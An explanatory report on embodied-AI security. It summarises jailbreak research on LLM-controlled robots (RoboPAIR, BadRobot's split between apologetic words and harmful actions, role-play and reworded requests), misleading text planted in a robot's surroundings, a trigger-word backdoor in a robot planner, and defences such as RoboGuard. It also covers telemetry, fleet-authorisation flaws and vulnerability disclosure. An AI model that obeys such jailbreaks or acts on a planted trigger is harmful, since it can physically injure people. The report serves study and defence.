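*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design in which the language model answers each request with a short structured record. One field holds the sentence a loudspeaker reads out, and another lists the arm's actions, chosen from a fixed set of movements. When the researchers told a GPT-3.5-turbo robot assistant to attack a person with a knife, the model apologised in the reply field but put the movement in the action field. The motion controller reads only the action field, so the apology had no effect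 on the arm.

Their explanation is that developers train models to be safe mainly in ordinary language, whereas the action field looks more like computer code. They also define the problem formally. S_L is 1 if the words are safe and 0 if they are not, S_A does the same for the actions, and a robot counts as robust only if

S_L × S_A = 1

for every input. A test that reads only the model's replies measures S_L and says nothing about S_A. This may partly explain why, in the 2026 comparison of chat and robot control, the same models refused far fewer harmful requests once they controlled a simulated robot.

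A vision-language-action (VLA) model may have no way to reply in text. Li and colleagues' survey of VLA safety describes models that output movements as tokens, the units language models use for text. The demonstrations these models imitate normally show someone carrying out an instruction rather than declining it. The underlying language model may have learned to refuse earlier in training, but the imitation step doesn't teach it to turn a refusal into a safe movement.

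### Harmless words in the wrong room

The same movement can be safe or harmful depending on where a robot performs it. Huang and colleagues' survey of language-driven robots gives the example of "move forward", which is safe in an open hall and catastrophic at the edge of a cliff. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) uses the example of pouring boiling water, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

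A model can also fail when the words reveal the danger but it doesn't work out the consequence. Zhang and colleagues report an exchange in which the model refused to poison a person, then agreed to put the poison in the person's mouth. Better reasoning about language could fix this failure, but not the one with "move forward", where the model has to know what is in the room to recognize the danger.

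The first ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), uses this dependence on context to create difficult test questions. A language model takes a safety question with a known yes-or-no answer and adds a fact about the scene that reverses the answer. For example, watering a shelf of plants is fine, but not if an extension lead is lying between the pots. A filter that recognises dangerous words would give the same answer to both versions.

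### The first jailbreak experiments

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, which automatically searches for prompts that make a robot perform a harmful action. One language model proposes a prompt, and others score the response for harmfulness and for whether the robot could execute it. The team tested three systems on seven harmful actions each, with five trials per action.

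| System | What counted as success | Direct request | Request repeated with fewer details | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, NVIDIA's language model for self-driving cars | A plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics with a GPT-4o planner | The robot executes actions that achieve the harmful goal | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
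| Unitree Go2 with GPT-3.5 | The robot physically performs the requested action | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

Leaving out some details worked almost as well as the automated search. In Robey and colleagues' tests, the three systems refused 86–97% of requests that stated the harm openly and very few that left it out. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned", even without an attacker.

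An attack could also count as a physical success without causing physical damage. The Go2's bomb-delivery task consisted of walking forward one metre and sitting down. The robot did this without carrying a bomb, which somebody would have to supply in a real attack. The collision task is closer to harm that the robot could do unaided. Safety functions such as obstacle avoidance give little protection against a misled language model if the model can switch them off, as it could on the Go2. The robot would then walk into whatever was in front of it.

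Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests in seven categories, including physical harm, privacy violations and sabotage. GPT-4-turbo produced harmful actions for 25% of them when asked directly. The rate rose to 83% with role-play, 66% with a method that exploits the gap between words and actions, and 65% with harmless-sounding rewording. Existing chatbot jailbreaks lowered the rate to between 1% and 14%, because they conflict with the model's instructions to act as a robot.

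Results varied widely by type of harm. GPT-4-turbo complied with 79% of direct requests for sabotage but only 24% of those for physical harm, so sabotage usually did not require a jailbreak. In tests on real robotic arms, with 35 requests per method, the attacks succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for direct requests.

### Newer models and other routes

The models in these experiments are old, and GPT-4o already showed signs of improvement. Role-play succeeded on 88% of requests to GPT-3.5-turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o. A 45% attack success rate is still very high for a machine that can hold a knife, and the 2026 comparison suggests that the gap between chat and action has not closed.

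In a June 2026 opinion piece, Barez describes a similar pattern in tests he ran with colleagues. A range of robots rejected openly malicious commands but carried out hazardous ones presented as fiction. The article gives no success rates, so it cannot show whether newer models resist such commands better than those of 2024.

Evidence on VLAs is thinner. Promptfoo's *Agentic Robot Instruction Attack*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists four recent VLAs (π0, π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T-N1.5) as vulnerable to an attack called SABER. The entry relies on the original researchers' results and reports no independent confirmation.

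An attacker may be able to redirect a robot without speaking to it, by placing text in its surroundings. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes research by Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and colleagues in which such text redirected a machine's decisions. *Hacking Embodied AI*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, says such text steered autonomous driving, drone landing and tracking tasks without any change to the software. Checking who gave the command would not help in these cases, because the user is innocent.

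### A toy hand and a hijacked humanoid

Two demonstrations for robotics and security audiences attracted wide attention because the robots moved. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports on one from the IROS 2026 robotics conference, in which a hacked robot stabbed an artificial hand. The researchers' own account, *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), describes something more limited.

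| Koetsier's report | The researchers' account |
|---|---|
| The headline refers to a "humanoid robot scenario" | One UR5e arm on a wheeled base, with an overhead camera |
| Near-100% success "across various robot models" | 97–100% success in generating harmful plans, across seven language models |
| The vulnerability is almost impossible to detect until too late | A formal study of defences is left to future work |

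A robot received a request to serve an apple that included a trigger word. Its planner produced a sequence of actions that began normally and ended with picking up a toy knife and cutting a toy hand. The attack was a backdoor, so the attacker had to supply the training data or control the fine-tuning beforehand.

The demonstration shows that an ordinary research arm will carry out a harmful plan if nothing checks the plan first. Al Nahian and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran on the arm, so there is no physical success rate. The demonstration also doesn't show how badly the movement could injure someone. Koetsier quotes the claim in the paper's conclusion that the threat "can be fatal", but a test with a toy knife and a toy hand cannot establish that.

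In the other demonstration, the research group DARKNAVY hijacked humanoid robots at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. According to Recorded Future, voice commands and short-range wireless attacks could each take over a robot, and the attack could then spread to nearby robots, including some not in active use. Press coverage also described a hijacked robot knocking over a mannequin. This shows control over the robot's movements, but it is weak evidence of how seriously a person would be injured.

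Recorded Future warns of "physical botnets", groups of hijacked robots under one attacker's control. These are possible in principle because an attack can spread between neighbouring robots. How far it would spread through a warehouse depends on the distance between the robots, their software versions and how soon someone notices. The company also considers a major incident within ten years "almost certain", but it gives no calculation, and it sells the kind of monitoring it recommends.

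The two demonstrations call for different defences. A check on the planner's output could have stopped the arm from cutting the toy hand, but it would not stop an intruder who connects over Bluetooth and sends movement commands straight to the controller.

### Checking the plan against the room

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a defence called RoboGuard, which has two parts:

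- The rule writer is a separate language model. It receives the designer's general rules, such as not harming people, along with a description of the robot and its current map. It never sees the user's request, so a cleverly worded request cannot mislead it. It turns each rule into a constraint for this particular scene, such as staying out of the area where a person is standing.
- The plan checker is conventional software. It goes through the planned actions in order and compares them with the constraints. If the plan breaks one, the checker replaces it with a safe alternative.

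The complete safety condition is

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φ_n

where each φ is one rule applied to the scene and the symbol ∧ means "and". Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checker never passes a plan that violates φ_safe. The proof doesn't cover a constraint that the rule writer leaves out, and this is where the failures occurred. In some tests, for example, the rule writer had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

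The simulations tested 70 harmful requests in each of three kinds of environment, giving 210 tests per attack. RoboPAIR's prompts succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see the map and the constraints, and adapt to them, succeeded against RoboGuard 5.2% of the time. On a real Jackal robot, the attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it.

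Even a 2.3% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts would be about 50%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation is a good reason to lock the robot or call the operator after a few blocked plans.

RoboGuard allowed all ten of the safe tasks tested. This is encouraging but leaves a lot of uncertainty, because a guard that wrongly blocked a quarter of legitimate tasks would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time. The tasks were also easy to judge, since they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. Borderline tasks, such as handing a cook a knife, would better test how often the guard wrongly blocks legitimate work.

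RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map. In one physical test, the user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. When the robot found someone, the rule writer added a constraint and the checker blocked the approach. If a sensor attack had kept the person off the map, the rule writer would not have added the constraint.

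### How well models judge physical danger

RoboGuard's rule writer needs a good understanding of physical danger, which the ASIMOV benchmarks measure. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which contains written injury scenarios, images paired with a particular robot's operating limits, and videos of developing hazards. The injury scenarios are based on records from about 100 US hospitals with emergency departments.

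*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, summarises tests in which every major model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the operating limits in at least 30% of cases. Models did better with text than with video or actions, and small models that can run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. A robot that keeps its safety reasoning on board to avoid network delays may therefore be worse at judging danger.

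These models date from 2025, and the benchmark tests judgement, not the movements of a real robot. But the 30% figure is a strong argument against relying on a language model as the only safeguard. How the model reasons also matters. In one set of RoboGuard tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model writing the rules reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it wrote the constraints directly.

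Some hazards, such as a stove left on after cooking, only appear over several steps. *RoboSafe* describes a guardrail that checks a robot's actions while it works, and reports a more than threefold improvement over unguarded robots on long tasks with such hazards.

A simpler check compares the robot's words with its actions. Zhang and colleagues tested such a check on the open-source model Llava-1.5. The success rate of attacks that exploit a mismatch between words and actions fell from 36% to 21%, but the rate for attacks that reword a harmful request to sound harmless fell only from 60% to 58%. The difference makes sense, because a model that accepts a reworded request both agrees to it and carries it out, so there is no mismatch to detect.

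### Limits on force and speed

A limit on force or speed needs no judgement from a language model. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, sets limits for each part of the body. Steady pressing must stay below 65 newtons on the face and 140 newtons on the hand, for example. For brief impacts, it relates force to speed by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(μk)

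Here v is the highest permitted speed, F the force limit, k the stiffness of the body part, and μ a combined mass of the robot and the body part. For a blow to the chest, the specification gives a limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective body mass of 40 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 12 kg could then move at up to about 0.58 m/s. An arm that normally moves at 1 m/s would take about 1.7 times as long whenever a person was within reach, but it could still do all of its tasks.

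These limits are meant for blunt contact, so they protect people from the robot's body but not from whatever it is holding. Pressing a knife against a hand with 10 newtons of force stays far below the hand's force limit. But if the knife's tip has an area of 0.1 mm², the pressure is 10,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than 30 times the highest pressure the specification allows anywhere on the hand. Pouring hot water from a kettle takes almost no force.

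Barez argues for a physical emergency brake and for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. A zone would help with the knife and the kettle as well as collisions, as long as the robot knows where the people are. Engineers could enforce it with control barrier functions, which correct any movement that would cross a boundary. But a strict zone also rules out legitimate work close to people. A care robot that may never touch a patient can't help one out of bed, so care robots would need exceptions, which an attacker could try to exploit.

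### When the owner is the attacker

Everything so far assumes that the owner wants the robot to be safe. An owner who wants to hurt someone can remove the guard, install different software or bolt a weapon to the frame. Only the manufacturer, the seller and the law can do much about that.

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their mobile robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' intended uses where possible. They did not object to existing technology that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

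The pledge binds the companies that signed it, but not their customers. Unitree signed, but according to Robey and colleagues, its Go2 has since been fitted with guns and flamethrowers and has appeared in active war zones. A company that sells thousands of robots to the public cannot realistically investigate every buyer. Other manufacturers never signed, including Ghost Robotics, which had already exhibited its Vision 60 robot with a rifle in 2021.

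Armies now use machines built for combat, which the pledge doesn't cover. Recorded Future describes a Ukrainian ground robot with a 12.7 mm machine gun and reports that in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned systems.

Laws on armed robots are piecemeal. Since 2018, US federal law has prohibited flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, but this doesn't apply to robots on the ground. A California law requires police forces to get approval from their local elected body for military equipment, including robots. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots, with exceptions for the military and bomb disposal. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

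### For and against a ban

A ban on arming general-purpose robots is easier to apply than the command filters discussed earlier, because an inspector can see a gun mount, while a filter has to infer what a user intends. Supporters also argue that a weapon which keeps its operator out of danger makes violence easier to choose, and the companies behind the 2022 letter worried that armed robots would damage public trust in all other robots. A ban would also limit the harm from hijacking. Someone who hijacks an unarmed robot dog can use it to trip or film people, but if the dog carries a rifle, the same security flaw could let them shoot someone.

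The military case against a ban is that armed robots can do dangerous work that soldiers would otherwise have to do, as they did in the Ukrainian assault. A robot also has no life to protect, so its operator can wait longer before firing. And a country that gives up armed robots has no guarantee that its enemies will do the same.

Police forces make a similar argument about rare emergencies. In 2016, Dallas police used a remotely controlled robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to allow the city's police to use robots for lethal force as a last resort, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. A broad ban could also cover bomb-disposal robots, some of which fire a charge to disable a bomb.

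The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the pledge and the Massachusetts bill both leave room for military use. The case for banning private ownership of armed robots is strong, because none of the main arguments against a ban applies to private owners. It is harder to decide whether police should have them. A police force might need an armed robot only once in many years, but it would have to keep the robot secure against intruders the whole time.

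## Misuse of sensors, remote access and fleet services

A robot can harm people without touching them, because its cameras, microphones and maps record the places where they live and work. Many commercial robots send some of this information to their maker in automatic reports called telemetry. The same connection often carries commands and updates back to the robot, so anyone who can misuse the connection may be able to watch a home, control the robot or reach other devices on the owner's network.

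### What robots send to their makers, and why

Most reasons for collecting telemetry are sensible. A technician can use reported motor temperatures and battery voltages to diagnose a failing joint without a visit, and reports from thousands of robots can reveal a bad batch of batteries. A vacuum uploads its map so that the owner can choose a room in an app. When a delivery robot gets stuck, a remote operator may need to look through its camera to steer it free. Recordings of successes and failures can also become training data for the robot's next model.

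Owners also expect a vacuum's app to work when they are away from home, according to a passage from The Verge quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026). A home router usually blocks connections that start outside the home but allows those that start inside, so the vacuum opens a connection to its maker's server and keeps it open. The server sends the owner's commands back through that connection, and the router cannot distinguish them from commands sent by someone else.

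According to Fortune (2026), software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries while trying to steer his own DJI Romo with a games controller. He had extracted the security token that proved he owned his vacuum, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of the others too. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) reports that he found a journalist's vacuum in another country, saw that it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80%, and produced an accurate map of the house.

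Remote diagnosis carries similar risks. After a researcher's report in May 2026, Yarbo, which makes lawn-mowing and snow-clearing robots, admitted that its diagnostic system had given owners too little visibility and control. Its robots had also used shared passwords. An intruder who gets into a robot this way is on the owner's network and can probe the laptops and printers connected to it.

### What the Unitree G1 sent

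For *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) inspected the hardware, stored software, Bluetooth set-up and network traffic of the G1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree. On 9 September 2025, they recorded ten minutes of the robot's outgoing messages just before it encrypted them, so the contents were readable.

The G1 connected to two servers within five seconds of starting up, and reconnected after any interruption. Every 300 seconds it sent a report of about 4.5 KB containing:

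- the voltage, current, temperature and charge of its battery
- its orientation, and the state of every joint
- a list of its software services and whether each was running
- its use of processor, memory and storage.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a longer report on the same robot, reports that the servers are in China's network infrastructure. It found no privacy policy, request for consent or way to opt out, and no light or sound to show that the robot was recording or transmitting.

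The longer report's summary also says that the G1 transmits audio, visual and spatial data, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The robot's programs pass sound, video and laser scans to one another, and its software includes a tool for streaming video to the cloud. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they could not confirm from their limited inspection that these channels were used for surveillance.

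In ten minutes the G1 sent 187,378 bytes to the main server, an average of about 2.5 kilobits per second. The report also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, about 400 times as much, which would have produced 77 MB. The higher figure may be the connection's speed during short bursts. At the lower average, the main connection could not have carried continuous video, or continuous speech at ordinary quality, during those ten minutes. It could easily have carried text, since a transcript of a ten-minute conversation takes up only about 9 KB. These totals leave out a third server, which the robot's chat service also uses.

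The total data recorded for the main server is smaller than a typical phone photo, although Security Boulevard's *Humanoid Robots are Walking Trojan Horses* describes the G1 as "continuously streaming vast amounts of information".

Mayoral-Vilches also infers that Unitree designed the system for covert surveillance. He notes that the robot restarts its telemetry programs if someone stops them, encrypts its settings and resists debugging. These features would help a company that wanted to spy, but they also have ordinary uses. Many machines restart failed programs automatically, and encrypted settings keep out intruders as well as owners. Yarbo's robots restored deleted files, which the company says was meant to protect against accidental damage, though it accepts that the feature could reduce trust. The lack of notice is a serious failing whatever Unitree intended.

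According to the two studies, the transmissions breach Articles 6 and 13 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which require a legal basis for processing personal data and notice to the people concerned. That claim depends partly on whether battery readings and joint positions count as personal data. They may if Unitree can link them to a person, for example through an account.

In another experiment, the team ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's own computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on Unitree's cloud service. The service rejected an anonymous login, and the team chose not to log in with certificates found on the robot. The test shows that a compromised robot can run attack tools inside a network, but not that the prepared attacks would have worked. The team concludes that robots need AI agents like this one to defend them. Mayoral-Vilches founded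 Alias Robotics, which develops the agent, so the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Unitree's public reply addressed security more than privacy. In a statement of 29 September 2025, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the company acknowledged "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and said it had completed most of the fixes. The quoted statement does not mention telemetry. Piacente's *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* reports that Unitree stopped responding to the researchers after an initial exchange.

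### How one certificate could reach a whole fleet

Shark vacuums identify themselves to an Amazon cloud service with digital certificates. According to Tom's Hardware, someone with one vacuum's certificate could command others because the manufacturer, SharkNinja, had never restricted each certificate to its own vacuum.

A security tester quoted by Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, calls this an "authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation decides what they may do. For a certificate c and a vacuum r, a safe rule would be

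allow(c, r) = valid(c) and r is the vacuum that c belongs to.

Shark's rule left out the condition after "and", so any valid certificate worked on any Shark vacuum in the same Amazon region.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a region has 674,000 vacuums and that each certificate has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking in a year. Under the safe rule, a vacuum's owner faces a one-in-a-million risk from leaks. Under Shark's rule, one leak anywhere exposes everyone, and the chance of at least one is

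1 − (1 − 0.000001)^674,000 ≈ 49%.

An attacker can buy a Shark vacuum and extract its certificate, so no leak is needed. The certificate worked on every unit from anywhere with an internet connection. The Go2's shared encryption key also worked on every unit, but an attacker had to be within Bluetooth range of each robot.

Fleet consoles and update channels create the same problem. Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET, interviewed in Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, says that attackers can gain far more from these services than from a single robot. Updating robots in stages limits how many receive a malicious update before someone notices. Staged updates would not have helped with the Shark flaw, which attackers could exploit without an update.

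A central service also lets the maker protect every robot at once. The researcher who found the Shark flaw says he reported it on 1 March 2026, and CyberInsider dates the flaw's publication to 13 July. SharkNinja changed its cloud permissions on 20 July, 141 days after the report and a week after publication.

### A toy whose memory anyone could change

Eilik and Eiliko are pocket-sized companion robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab. In Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, Azdoufal explains that "the brain isn't in the robot". The toy sends speech to servers in Beijing, where a language model writes the reply. Some of these services required no login, so a stranger could read conversations or change the instructions that shaped a robot's personality without stealing a certificate.

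TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes an investigation by The Verge in October 2026. A Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. He then remotely changed the toy's memory, and it told the reporter that his parents had died in a car accident. In a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Energize Lab's service also held profiles of more than 31,000 children.

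Azdoufal reported about 8.3 million exposed conversations, while The Verge reported 13 million. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta*, Energize Lab apologised, closed outside access, disabled the interface for remotely changing the robots' replies, and suspended long-term memory.

### Seen, reachable and hacked

Headlines about security flaws in robot fleets often give the largest available number. This may be the number of robots that someone saw on a network, that would have accepted a command, or that someone controlled. The table combines figures from Modern Robotics & A.I., Cybernews and TechSpot.

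| | Shark vacuums | Eilik and Eiliko |
|---|---|---|
| Known to exist | More than 1.5 million serial numbers seen in one region in 24 hours | About 171,000 made, of which about 74,500 were registered |
| Possibly reachable | About 674,000 that gave a reply linked to the command feature | 61,500–68,000 active in the past year |
| Controlled in reported tests | A second vacuum that the researcher had bought | Test robots, including the reporter's |
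| Known criminal control of robots | No public evidence | No public evidence |

No one has shown that the 674,000 vacuums were hacked. This is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder with valid access may leave few traces unless the maker keeps good logs.

Counting hijacked robots can also understate a privacy breach. Someone who read Energize Lab's database could learn a child's name and fears without sending any command to the toy. In March 2026, criminals had installed malware on one of the company's servers through the website of a college that shared the server. Azdoufal found no evidence that the criminals had altered the robots' firmware.

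### The case for restricting foreign-made robots

Mayoral-Vilches argues that putting a G1 in a workplace is "equivalent to installing a foreign intelligence collection platform". Governments have begun to act on similar concerns, mostly about drones and cars. The American Security Drone Act of 2023 stops federal agencies from buying or operating drones from Chinese and certain other foreign makers. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission blocked most new foreign-made drone models from the US market. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans passenger cars with certain connectivity or self-driving software linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027.

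The American Security Robotics Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying or using ground robots, including humanoids, from China and other designated adversaries. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors.

The argument for such restrictions has five premises:

- The robot works where it can gather information that matters to national security.
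- It can send that information to its maker or take orders from it.
- The maker's government can force the maker to cooperate.
- The buyer cannot reliably detect or prevent this.
- Excluding the country's products reduces the risk by enough to justify the cost.

Whether a robot can gather sensitive information depends on where it works. The case that it can is strong for a robot that patrols a military base, moderate for one used by police, and weak for one that vacuums an ordinary living room. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he was worried about a British police force testing a Go2 with a known Bluetooth flaw.

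The recorded G1 reports contained machine data and no camera images. However, the robot receives updates from its maker, and testing today's software cannot rule out that a later update will add images to the reports.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. The law is good evidence that the authorities could demand a robot maker's help, but not that they have done so.

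Buyers can sometimes detect misuse. The volume of traffic would usually reveal continuous video, even if the traffic is encrypted, but a short transcript could go unnoticed among ordinary reports. Blocking all outside connections would stop both, but it would also disable many of the functions the buyer paid for.

The premise about excluding a country's products is the most disputed, because serious flaws appear in robots from many countries. SharkNinja is based in Massachusetts, and the American-made Vision 60 let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras. Fortune (2017) reported flaws in robots from Japan's SoftBank, China's UBTech and Denmark's Universal Robots, which has an American owner. A ban on Chinese products would have left most of these flaws in place.

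This reply is convincing about outside attackers but does not address the concern about the maker. A robot with no security flaws still accepts updates from its manufacturer, and a hostile government could use that access. Country of origin is therefore relevant to whether a buyer can trust the maker, even though it is a poor guide to software quality.

Verifiable requirements would deal with outside attackers directly. An inspector could buy two robots and check that credentials from one cannot command the other, a test that would have exposed the Shark flaw. The inspector could also compare a published list of data and destinations with what the robot actually sends. The main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start in December 2027 and require connected products, wherever they come from, to resist unauthorised access and collect only the data they need. Since September 2025 the EU's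 Data Act has required sellers to tell buyers what data a connected product generates. In Britain, Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* used a flaw in a small home robot to argue for legislation. UK law has banned universal default passwords since April 2024.

Restricting robots by the maker's country is reasonable for military bases and similar sites, because the possible harm is large and nobody can inspect future updates in advance. These sites still need the technical requirements, since an American robot with an open control panel is also a threat. The case for a general ban is much weaker. IEEE Spectrum reports that security researchers study Unitree's robots because they are available and affordable. A ban would take away that access to affordable robots, both for these researchers and for laboratories and small firms.

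### Keeping data under the owner's control

Data that stays on the robot cannot leak from the maker's server. A vacuum can build and store its map locally. For remote viewing, the vacuum and the owner's phone can encrypt the map so that the server relays it but cannot read it. Conversation is harder to process locally, because large language models need more computing power than a cheap toy has. Local processing gives little protection, however, once an intruder controls the robot. The Shark flaw, for example, let an attacker run commands on the vacuum, where the map and Wi-Fi password were stored.

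Data minimisation means collecting only what a stated purpose requires and deleting it afterwards. Energize Lab did not need a nightly profile with 24 categories of personal information to answer a child's question. A humanoid's maker could replace 288 detailed reports a day with a daily temperature summary and an extra report after a fault, but gradual changes in a joint may then be harder to spot before it fails. Deletion promises also need checking. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* reports that Energize Lab kept audio clips it had promised in its privacy policy to delete after processing.

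Putting the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network is cheap and works well against some attacks. It keeps someone who has broken into the robot from reaching the owner's laptop, and it keeps an infected laptop from intercepting the robot's data. This second protection matters for the G1, which shares sensor data unencrypted on its local network. But a separate network with normal internet access does not stop telemetry or commands that arrive through the maker's cloud. Blocking the telemetry servers as well would stop known transmissions until the maker changed the servers' addresses.

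Letting owners control telemetry deals with consent more directly. Yarbo says it will allow remote diagnosis only after the owner approves, and will record who connected, when and why. This would be a clear improvement, though the owner would still have to trust the company to keep honest records. A switch on the robot that physically disconnects the camera and microphone requires less trust, but a robot that navigates by camera cannot work while its camera is disconnected.

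Keeping a robot offline can stop it from receiving security updates. Yarbo told owners that they could keep their robots offline without losing their warranty, but that they would have to reconnect briefly to receive the security update. Makers could remove the need to reconnect by also offering signed updates that owners can install from a USB stick.

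## Flaw-finding research as help to defenders and attackers

The public knows about the Shark certificates and Energize Lab's open servers because independent researchers looked for flaws and reported them. Their reports are dual-use in the research sense, since a maker needs much the same details to repair a flaw as an attacker needs to exploit it. The dispute is over who should get those details and when.

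### Coordinated disclosure

The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, which has four steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker.
2. The maker reproduces the problem and prepares a fix.
3. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a public identifier, usually a number in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
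4. The researcher publishes the findings, ideally after owners have received the fix.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) gives a timeline for the disclosure of two flaws that Laflamme and a colleague found in Unitree's Go2 robot dog. They wrote to Unitree on 29 October 2025 and had a reply the next day. By 18 November the company had reproduced both flaws. The researchers first tried to get identifiers for the flaws on 5 January 2026 and received them on 20 February, within hours of asking a different organisation. Unitree sent out an update on 24 February, and Laflamme published that week.

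Even in this fairly smooth case, Laflamme expects one of the flaws to remain in the Go2's EDU version because of that version's purpose, so its owners will probably have no fix for a published flaw.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to wait

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the maker to finish fixing it. It also warns owners, who can often protect themselves before a fix exists, for example by turning off Bluetooth. Other researchers can build on the published knowledge. Laflamme, for instance, started his Go2 work with tools that a community of Unitree enthusiasts had released.

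Attackers can use the same tools and read the same reports as defenders. They may be ready to exploit a flaw within days, while a fleet of robots can take months to update.

A simple comparison shows when publishing early helps. Suppose a flaw leads to h₀ attacks a week while it is secret and h₁ after publication, and that owners have to wait T₀ weeks for a fix if the researcher stays silent and T₁ weeks if the researcher publishes. Publishing reduces the number of attacks only if

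h₁T₁ < h₀T₀

If publishing a flaw makes attacks ten times as frequent, it reduces the total number of attacks only if it cuts the wait for a fix to less than a tenth. When a cooperative maker needs another ten weeks, publication would have to produce a fix in under one week, which is unlikely. When a maker has stopped answering and the wait could last two years, a fix within ten weeks would be enough. Whether to publish therefore depends at least as much on the maker's behaviour as on the flaw.

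### UniBLEed

In 2026 Laflamme turned to the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid that sends Unitree regular reports on its joints and battery. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme spent about three months on the research, which he called UniBLEed, and found two ways to gain root access, meaning unrestricted control of a computer. One started over Bluetooth and the other over a network connection.

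This computer runs the G1's motors, camera and speaker. Laflamme says an intruder could spy on people or switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kg. He demonstrated control of the computer and inferred the risk of injury from that.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Laflamme discovers that Unitree's cloud service will release a robot's secret key to someone who doesn't own the robot |
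| July | Unitree adds an ownership check to the cloud service |
| 6 August | Unitree pays a $5,000 reward for the two findings |
| 27 August | Laflamme publishes his research |
| 1 September | Unitree releases firmware 1.5.5.0, according to Laflamme |

The identifier for the Bluetooth flaw also appeared on 27 August, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable.

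The cloud fix, an ownership check, protected every robot without requiring a firmware update. By the day of publication, the Bluetooth attack worked only for someone who had an account linked to the target robot or had obtained its key earlier. Paganini's phrase "any G1 within Bluetooth range" is therefore too broad for the period after the fix. The check did not stop the attack that starts on the network, and fixing that attack required new firmware.

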